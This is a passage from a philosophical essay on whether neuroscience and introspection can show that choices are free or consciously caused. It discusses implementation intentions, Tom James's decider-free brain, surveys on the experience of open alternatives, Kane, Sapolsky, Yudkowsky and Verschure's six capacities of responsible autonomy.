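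The objection is that the experiments compare people who have a plan with people who don't, not conscious plans with unconscious ones. The plan might work because the brain has stored a link between a situation and a response, in which case the conscious experience of forming the plan would add nothing. Gollwitzer's own explanation strengthens this objection, because he thinks that people with such plans notice the situation more easily and then respond automatically, without another conscious decision. The woman who planned to examine herself after Sunday's shower may not need a conscious intention to do it on Sunday.

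But the participants formed their plans consciously, by reading an instruction, thinking about their week and choosing a suitable time. If people can form such plans only in this way, consciousness helps to cause the action by making the plan possible. Researchers could test this by teaching some participants the same link between situation and response without their awareness, for instance by flashing words too briefly to see. If these participants did as well as those with conscious plans, the effect would not require consciousness. If they did worse, and the two groups had learned the link equally well, this would be better evidence for conscious causation than a difference between people with and without plans.

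### A brain without a decider

In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (preprint 2025; *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2026), the neuroscientist Tom James argues that we should not look for a deciding stage in the brain. He criticises what he calls the sense-think-act model, or "sandwich" model, in which the brain first perceives, then decides and then acts.

James points out that people select actions all the time without deliberating. Someone choosing from a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each towards one place and not another, and her muscles keep her upright as she points to a dish. Perception and action also affect each other continuously, since moving her eyes changes what she sees, which changes where she looks next. This is hard to see in experiments that show a stimulus and then wait for a button press, because they let perception affect action but not the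 reverse.

James illustrates the alternative with a robot that has a few simple circuits, including one that turns it towards targets and another that makes it back away from collisions. When the targets are in alcoves along the walls, the robot starts following the walls, as if it had worked out a strategy. No part of it represents that strategy or decides to adopt it. James suggests that a human decision may similarly be a description of how many sensory and motor circuits behave, and not one of the steps that produce the behaviour.

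James concludes that decisions never cause actions. When someone steps on a sharp object and screams, he says, neural activity causes both the pain and the scream, and the pain does not cause the scream. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which nobody can move without moving part of the object. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he adds that decisions do exist and that talking about them is useful, but that the brain doesn't need a decision-making process to behave as though it had one.

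The claim about brain organisation and the claim about causes need separate support. Other research fits the idea that there is no single decider. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* notes considerable overlap between the brain regions that select actions and those that control them. But a brain without a central decider can still have a decision process. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* models a choice between crisps and a carrot as a race between accumulators, which settles the choice without a central decider. Maoz and colleagues modelled choices between charities in much the same way.

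The idea that sensory and motor links alone are enough is less plausible. Nield (2026), in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, points out that James did no experiments or brain scans. *How action selection can be embodied* says that very few scientists would still explicitly defend the sandwich model, but also calls it highly unlikely that decisions are purely links between a situation and a movement. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *From value to movement* (2025) reports that a region of the rodent brain plays a causal role in economic decisions regardless of which movements the animal has to make. Soon's participants also decided whether to add or subtract before they could know which button to press. Deciding can therefore be partly separate from choosing a movement, even if it does not happen in one place or at one moment.

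James's conclusion about causes is a version of the exclusion argument with a stronger premise. He treats decisions as non-physical and says that only physical things can cause actions. He presents this as physicalism, but many physicalists believe that a decision is a physical event, and his argument doesn't show that they are wrong. His comparison with the centre of gravity doesn't settle the matter either. A lorry with a high centre of gravity is more likely to tip over in a bend, and moving the cargo to the floor makes the lorry safer. If a cause is something that makes a difference, the height of the centre of gravity is a cause, even though the only way to change it is to move something.

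If James is right only about how the brain is organised, there may be no single moment at which a decision occurs, and comparing the start of the RP with W time would be a poor test of whether consciousness comes first. An intention could then be a pattern across many circuits that lasts for some time and influences what those circuits do. People's actions would still be their own, and they could still respond to reasons. Whether a conscious intention caused an action would depend on whether changing the intention changed the action, as on the difference-making account.

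James also restricts his argument to fairly simple decisions, excluding long periods of reasoning and problem-solving. His argument therefore applies more directly to Libet's finger movements than to Peter's trip to Paris. To explain the trip without appealing to a plan, James would have to show how Peter's decision on Monday could get him to the station on Friday through circuits that respond to his current surroundings.

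## Does explaining the feeling explain the choice away?

Even if neuroscientists one day trace every step by which the brain produces the feeling of choosing, that alone would not show that the feeling is an illusion. Many people would conclude that it did, but scientists can already explain much of how people see tables, and nobody treats that explanation as evidence that tables don't exist.

### When an explanation undermines an experience

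A causal explanation undermines an experience only if the person would have had the experience whether or not its object was there. A woman sees a table because light bounces off it into her eyes, so she would stop seeing it if someone took it away. But many people who lose a hand still feel it, because the parts of the brain that represented the hand remain active. This is a *debunking explanation*, because it shows that they would have the feeling with or without a hand, and so the feeling is no evidence that the hand is there.

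People easily mistake an incomplete explanation for a debunking one. A researcher could explain why the woman sees a table by describing only her visual cortex, even though the table caused the activity there. Similarly, a description of the brain activity behind the feeling of choosing need not mention choice. To learn whether choice plays a part, we would still have to find out what causes that activity.

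We can express the rule as a formula for updating the odds that someone made a choice:

odds after the feeling = odds before × P(feeling if she chose) / P(feeling if she did not)

Suppose a person has the feeling of agency during 98 per cent of the movements she makes and 5 per cent of those a machine makes for her. If the odds that she made a particular movement were even, the feeling raises them to about 20 to 1. If she had the feeling during 98 per cent of both, it wouldn't change the odds. A debunking explanation shows that the feeling is equally likely either way. It therefore removes a reason to believe that she made the movement, but doesn't show that she didn't.

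Whether explaining the feeling of agency explains the choice away depends on what "choice" means. The feeling relies largely on signals from a person's own motor system. When a machine lifts her finger, those signals are usually missing, and so is the feeling. The explanation therefore supports treating the feeling as evidence that she made the movement herself.

The feeling of agency is much weaker evidence that a conscious intention caused the action. If Wegner is right that people infer agency from a fitting thought just before the action, they would feel the same if an unconscious process had produced both the thought and the action. The comparator model doesn't strengthen this evidence, because a comparator registers that the motor system issued a command, not whether a conscious intention prompted it. *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota,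 2020) argues that the real threat from Libet's findings is that, if they hold up, people do not will their actions freely in the way they experience themselves as doing. But conscious intentions may still cause actions, and the experiments with if-then plans offer some evidence of this that doesn't depend on how anyone felt.

The feeling is also a poor guide to whether a choice responds to reasons. In the experiment by Pech and colleagues, people felt that they willed unrewarded choices almost as much as rewarded ones. This matters less, because researchers can change people's reasons and see whether their choices change.

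The feeling of agency appears to be equally likely whether or not people have open alternatives when they choose. Motor commands, predictions and inferences about causes would produce the same feeling in a deterministic world, so having it is not evidence for or against determinism.

Some libertarians disagree. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, quote the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who argues that we should assume things are as they appear unless we have strong reasons for doubt, because otherwise we would have to give up much of what we think we know about the world. But when we see a table, we can trust our eyes because the table helps to explain what we see. No known explanation of the feeling of choosing requires the future to be open. Even if people do make undetermined choices, the feeling may depend on their having chosen, not on the choice being undetermined.

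### Do people experience the future as open?

Determinism would make the feeling of choosing inaccurate only if the feeling includes open alternatives. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, distinguish three things that a person might mean by "I can do otherwise":

- I could do otherwise even if everything up to now were exactly the same.
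- I would do otherwise if I wanted or tried to.
- Nothing I know or believe rules out either option.

Determinism conflicts with the feeling that we could have acted differently with everything else the same, including our desires, but not with the feeling that we could have acted differently if our desires had been different. The philosopher John Searle says that people have the first feeling in everyday action. John Stuart Mill disagreed, saying that when he chose not to murder someone, he was aware that he could have done it only if his desire to do it had been stronger than his horror at it.

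Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, pointed out that philosophers were making claims about everyone's experience based only on their own. They asked 96 students who had not yet studied free will to imagine making a tough decision and then thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two per cent said they would mean that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires. Another 35 per cent said they would mean that they could have chosen otherwise "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same", and 3 per cent chose neither answer.

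Nahmias and colleagues also asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing between three flats. They said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and none of them described a self that settled an otherwise open choice. But people may not mention what they take for granted. They may also learn to report what a theory leads them to expect. In a 1927 study that Nahmias and colleagues review, trained observers chose between pairs of drinks. At first they described being drawn to one drink. They began to report "Self-activity" only after the experimenter, Honoria Wells, told them to pay close attention to something they felt was missing from their descriptions.

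Deery and colleagues objected that the students were recalling or imagining a past decision and might not have understood what "exactly the same" meant. In their own three studies, they first asked people whether it felt as if they could choose either of two options. Those who agreed then learned about "causal completeness", the idea that earlier events fully cause everything that happens, including decisions. It implies, for example, that if we replayed the past up to the moment Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, he would pick Biden again. To continue, people had to answer true-or-false questions about this idea correctly within two attempts.

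In the first study, people imagined steering a sledge left or right. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether causal completeness would mean there was "something mistaken" about how the decision had felt, or about their statement that they could have gone the other way. In the later studies, most people rated the statement that, if causal completeness was true, they "couldn't really have chosen differently". Scores above 4 mean people saw a conflict with determinism.

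| Situation | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Sledge, imagined as happening years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Two tree charities, imagined choice | 35 | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real donation | 37 | 5.78 |
| Trees or children with cancer, real donation | 40 | 5.85 |
| Two buttons, one of which pays a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| The same buttons: not knowing which one pays | 38 | 2.66 |

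The last group rated whether causal completeness would mean they had known which button paid the bonus. Their low score shows that people did not simply agree with whatever they read. But Honma and colleagues point out that this tested the wrong kind of uncertainty. According to the third reading of "I can do otherwise", people are uncertain about which option they will choose, not about which one pays.

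The wording is a more serious problem. Participants learned from the training materials that, under causal completeness, Obama's decision "had to happen". When they agreed that they could not have chosen differently either, this may show only that they had understood the lesson, not that they had experienced the future as open. Deery and colleagues reply that the question about the sledge used different words and gave the same result. That is true, but the question about how the decision felt tests the experience most directly, and it produced the weakest result of those that showed a conflict.

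People may also have misunderstood determinism despite the training. Honma and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues in which about 95 per cent of people who had passed a comprehension test still agreed with at least one statement that confused determinism with fatalism. A similar share agreed with a statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effect. But in one of Deery's charity groups, people who answered the training questions correctly at the first attempt saw more conflict with determinism than those who needed correcting (5.96 versus 4.82), so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the whole result.

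Deery and Nahmias, who led the two conflicting projects, later wrote a chapter together, *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023). They conclude that the limited evidence "appears to cut both ways" and that compatibilists still have to explain why some people report experiences that conflict with determinism.

### The limits of introspection

In *The Phenomenology of Agency and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher Terry Horgan argues that looking inward can't settle the matter, though he accepts much of what libertarians say about the experience. When someone makes a fist, she experiences herself, rather than her wishes or other mental states, as the source of the movement, and she feels that she could refrain. Horgan thinks she has this feeling even when she hands her purse to a man with a gun, although refusing would be foolish.

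A person who feels that she could refrain from acting can't tell from that feeling whether being able to refrain requires determinism to be false. Horgan explains this by arguing that understanding a concept mostly means being able to apply it to particular cases. She can easily recognise that she is acting freely without being able to work out the general conditions under which that experience would be accurate, just as a child can recognise a game without being able to define one.

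Horgan and Timmons (2022) add in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?* that not experiencing an action as caused differs from experiencing it as uncaused. Someone looking at a table doesn't see its atoms, but that doesn't mean she sees it as having none. People may likewise be unaware of what caused their choices, then mistakenly report that the choices seemed uncaused.

Horgan and Timmons ask readers to imagine two experiences of acting freely, one that leaves open whether the action has earlier causes and one in which the action seems to have none. They think nobody can imagine a difference between the two. If they are right, this is good evidence that people can't tell by introspection which experience they have. It is weaker evidence for their further claim that people have the first, which is compatible with determinism.

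The feeling of freedom might be partly accurate even if it presents alternatives as open when they are not. Deery compares it with seeing colour. An apple looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, but physics describes only a surface that reflects some wavelengths more than others. We can still correctly distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one. Similarly, people could be wrong that their alternatives are open in the strictest sense, yet right that they are exercising whatever abilities normally produce the feeling. Horgan and Timmons reply that anyone can tell by looking that colours seem to be on surfaces, but nobody can tell by introspection that free actions seem undetermined. If so, there may be no error for Deery's proposal to explain.

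### Nobody chooses what makes them choose

Sam Harris, in *Free Will* (2012), bases much of his case on experience. He points out that people don't know what they will think next until the thought appears, and that they can't choose a thought before thinking it. He argues that people who pay close attention will find they don't even experience the kind of freedom they say they have. The participants in the 1927 study who felt drawn towards one drink partly support him. But people who can't choose their next thought can still reject it once they have it, and their reasons for rejecting it can determine what they do.

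The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky makes a stronger case in *Determined* (2023). He thinks that arguments about Libet's timings miss the point because they leave out where the intention came from. He traces an action back through the brain activity of the previous second, that morning's hormones, adolescence, childhood, the womb and genes to the culture of the person's ancestors, and challenges his opponents to find a brain that produced a behaviour independently of this history. In one example, he argues that a student at a graduation ceremony and the man collecting the rubbish there would be in each other's places if they had swapped genes and every circumstance of their lives.

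*The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) summarises a similar argument about determinism, the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no control over either, so it seems that we have no control over our actions.

If determinism were false, that alone would not give people control over their choices. *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, an article in *Scientific American*, describes the sceptics' view that choices are either necessary outcomes of the past or random. If an undetermined event in a neuron made the graduate choose medicine over law, she would have no more control over that event than over her genes.

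Biola University's *Agency and Neuroscience* quotes the biologist Jerry Coyne, who argues that physics "simply and decisively" excludes the freedom to act differently if we reran our lives. That is too strong, because on many readings of quantum mechanics the laws give only probabilities, so the rerun could turn out differently. The sceptics' argument about randomness is better because it doesn't require determinism.

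The *Scientific American* article *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, by volition researchers, replies that "we" are our brain, so it makes no sense to say that our brain decides instead of us. This is a good answer to someone who treats the brain as an outside force, but not to Sapolsky, who agrees that we are our brains and denies that we are responsible for how they turned out.

Sapolsky makes a persuasive case that nobody is the ultimate source of her own character, but he doesn't show that people fail to author their actions or respond to reasons. A person can still read even though her schooling explains why she can. Similarly, her history may explain why she listens to good arguments without making her any less able to act on them.

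### Freedom in a deterministic world

Dennett and Nahmias think the freedom worth having is compatible with determinism. Nahmias and colleagues report that Dennett's model of a free action is Martin Luther's refusal to take back his writings, when he supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther's reasons were so clear to him that he could not seriously consider recanting. We don't usually think someone is less free because her reasons are decisive.

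Dennett also argues that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable in the ordinary sense. If a woman sees a ball flying towards her head, she ducks. Her ducking may have been determined, but she avoided the ball because she saw it coming, and someone who wasn't looking would have been hit. On this view, freedom grows as creatures become better at foreseeing and avoiding harm.

In the 3:16am interview *Questioning Willusionism*, Nahmias compares a choice to a falling leaf. When we say the leaf could have landed somewhere else, we probably mean that it would have if the wind had been slightly different. Nahmias doubts that we mean anything fundamentally different when we say a student could have picked another essay topic. But a leaf has no freedom, so a compatibilist has to add that the student's reasons, and not just outside circumstances, would have made the difference.

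Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, imagine a lightweight cap that scans all of a person's brain activity, letting neuroscientists know what she will decide before she does. For a compatibilist, it matters how they know. If they can see that she is comparing rents and will take the cheaper flat, they predict her choice from her reasons, which still explain it. If the cap changed her brain to make her take that flat, her own reasons would no longer explain the choice.

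William James called compatibilism a "quagmire of evasion" because he thought it kept the word "freedom" and changed its meaning. The objection is fair if people experience their alternatives as open and compatibilists offer only responsiveness to reasons, but it fails if people don't experience their alternatives that way.

Some recent compatibilists try to show that a person can have more than one option open even if determinism is true. Christian List argues that a person's psychological state can leave several actions possible even if her complete physical state does not, because many physical states amount to the same psychological state. *No Easy Compatibilism* objects that this and two similar proposals work only if we let either the past or the laws of nature vary. The person's brain is in one particular physical state, and if determinism is true, only one action can follow from it.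 List may have described a useful sense of "possible", but it doesn't give her open alternatives in the strict sense.

### Chance at the moment of decision

The philosopher Robert Kane thinks some decisions are undetermined but still under our control. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to help but also wants to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that her conflict creates indeterminacy in her neurons, so that either effort could succeed. Whichever one succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane calls such choices *self-forming actions* because they help to make her the kind of person who later acts without such a struggle.

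The main objection is that her choice would be a matter of luck. Suppose we could replay the moment 100 times, and the businesswoman helped in 60 replays and walked on in 40. Nothing about her up to the decision would differ between the replays, so nothing about her would explain why she helped in one and not in another. Kane replies that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. If a man swings his arm to smash a glass table and random activity in his nerves might have made him fail, he is still responsible when it breaks. That is convincing for the man, who was trying to do only one thing, but the businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things. Kane's answer better explains why either outcome would be hers than how she controlled which one occurred.

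In a survey by Malcolm Westcott that Nahmias and colleagues describe, people reported feeling least free when making difficult choices of this kind, between two important and apparently equal options. They felt freer when taking steps towards a long-term goal. This doesn't refute Kane's theory, which concerns where undetermined choices occur and not how free they feel, but it makes the feeling of freedom harder to use as support for the theory.

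In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives chance a different role. Mitchell argues that the laws of physics don't completely determine what a living thing will do, which leaves room for its organisation, including its goals and reasons, to determine the rest. Noise in the brain can also help an animal come up with new options or break a tie, so on this account people use chance rather than being controlled by it.

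It is less clear what physical indeterminism adds. Suppose that, according to physics, a group of neurons has a 60 per cent chance of firing. If the neurons fire in 60 per cent of such cases, the physical description already covers what happens. If they don't, physics is wrong about brains, and nobody has shown that it is. Mitchell can reply that the chance is 60 per cent only because of how the neurons are connected, which is a result of what the animal has learned. This is a plausible account of how reasons affect behaviour, but it would work equally well in a deterministic brain.

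Verschure also asks why brains that have evolved to control noise would let a special kind of noise make their decisions. Letting noise break ties might do no harm. In the best-fitting model of the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues, noise played a large role only when people had no reason to prefer either option.

### What a search is like from inside

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why people feel free. In a series of essays from 2008, he argues that the feeling of freedom is what searching through options feels like from the inside. The search might go as follows for a woman who is too warm.

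1. She thinks of some things to do: open the window, take off her jumper or put up with the heat.
2. She treats each of them as something she could do.
3. She imagines the results and rates them, say, at 8, 5 and 1.
4. She opens the window because it has the highest rating.

If the ratings and the procedure are fixed, she will open the window every time. But she can't know this before she compares the options, and to compare them she has to treat them all as possible. "I could take off my jumper" roughly means that she would take it off if that option came out best. According to Yudkowsky, people go wrong when they treat this "could" as a gap in the laws of nature.

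If choosing means responding to reasons, this account explains choice without replacing it. The search produces the action and responds to reasons. If she noticed a wasps' nest under the sill, the rating for opening the window would fall and she would take off her jumper instead. If the feeling occurs only during such a search, it is evidence that someone is really choosing. The feeling can also be wrong, and we can check whether it is. Luke, whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors, might treat going out as something he could do, although he would stay in even if going out rated highest.

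The same explanation debunks the feeling that our alternatives are open, because they would seem just as open in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks choice requires at least some determinism, since a person whose decisions didn't determine her actions would have no control over them. This is too strong if it means that decisions must always lead to the intended action, because someone whose decisions did so 99 times out of 100 would still have a great deal of control.

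The proposal is plausible but has little direct evidence. If it is right, options should feel less open as a person finishes comparing them. Researchers could test this by interrupting people at different points in a difficult choice and asking how open each option feels and, separately, how likely they are to take it. The proposal also has to explain why people feel they choose quick, arbitrary movements even though they hardly search.

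### Can freedom be measured?

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist in Spain, published the paper on *responsible autonomy* in November 2026. It proposes replacing the question of whether people have free will with six capacities that a person or an artificial system can have to different degrees. The paper treats all six as necessary. The table compares them with the four senses of choice, which Verschure doesn't use.

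| Capacity | What it involves | Closest sense of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Active Decoupling | Thinking about things that are not present, including what might happen | Responsiveness to reasons |
| Endogenous Drive | Acting from one's own needs and goals, not just reacting | Authorship |
| Leeway | Coming up with alternatives from one's own history and understanding | Responsiveness to reasons |
| Normative Self-Governance | Working out social norms and holding back impulses | Responsiveness to reasons |
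| Diachronic Integrity | Keeping to plans and commitments despite disruption | Conscious causation, if the plans are conscious |
| Experiential Ownership | Telling what one caused from what other people or things caused | Authorship |

None of these requires open alternatives. Philosophers usually use "leeway" to mean the ability to do otherwise, but Verschure uses it to mean a process that generates options, and says this process is deterministic.

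A profile of this kind could be more useful than a verdict that someone is or isn't free. A patient who gambles compulsively while taking dopamine medication might be good at imagining alternatives and understand why she should stop, but be unable to keep her resolution for a day. Doctors could check whether her ability to keep a resolution recovers when they lower the dose.

So far this is a proposal for measurement, without results. Verschure leaves the mathematics and the test to a companion paper. Some of the capacities may also be hard to measure. Existing measures of agency are only weakly related to each other, which suggests that Experiential Ownership may be one of these. Researchers would need to show that different tests of one capacity agree, and that the scores predict something, such as whether people keep their promises.

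Verschure also claims to dissolve the conflict between determinism and freedom, arguing that humans and many other animals have an inborn tendency to see events as the result of intentions. By itself, this tendency would be a reason to doubt what we see, since a frightened animal may freeze at a rustle in the grass whether or not a predator made it. Verschure's evidence from infants is better. Nine-month-olds respond differently to someone who teasingly withholds an object than to someone who accidentally drops it, so their perception depends partly on what the other person intends. This supports the view that intentions are real and that people can detect them, but it doesn't show that the intentions are free, or that they could have been different given the same past.

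### What neuroscience cannot settle

Neuroscientists can't tell from recordings whether the world is deterministic. A neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus presented twice, but the cause could be a small difference in its chemistry or in the signals from thousands of other cells. To show that the difference was due to chance, researchers would have to return the whole brain and its surroundings to exactly the same state and get a different result. Physicists haven't settled the question either, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics involve real chance and others are deterministic, yet they predict the same results for every experiment done so far. Even perfect prediction of people's choices wouldn't prove that the world is deterministic, since it would show only that those choices had reliable causes.

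Neuroscience also can't show which sense of choice responsibility requires. According to Deery and Nahmias, most philosophers agree that people can be responsible in several ways even if determinism is true. They disagree about whether anyone deserves to suffer for what she has done, apart from any good the punishment might do. Suppose a driver causes a crash and a scan reveals a brain tumour. Neurologists may be able to say whether the tumour made him less able to respond to reasons. If it didn't, they can't say whether that ability is enough to make him deserve prison. Sapolsky and Dennett could agree about every measurement of his brain and still disagree about whether he deserves it.

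These theories also don't explain why choosing feels like anything. A satellite navigation device compares routes and selects the fastest, presumably without feeling anything. Verschure suggests that consciousness helps people assign credit and blame after an action, because they can't apply a social norm in the fraction of a second before they move. Someone who feels that she herself broke a promise may be more likely to keep the next one. The sense of agency would then be useful even if it came too late to affect the action it accompanied. But a brain could presumably record who did what, and use that record to guide later choices, without anyone feeling that she had chosen.
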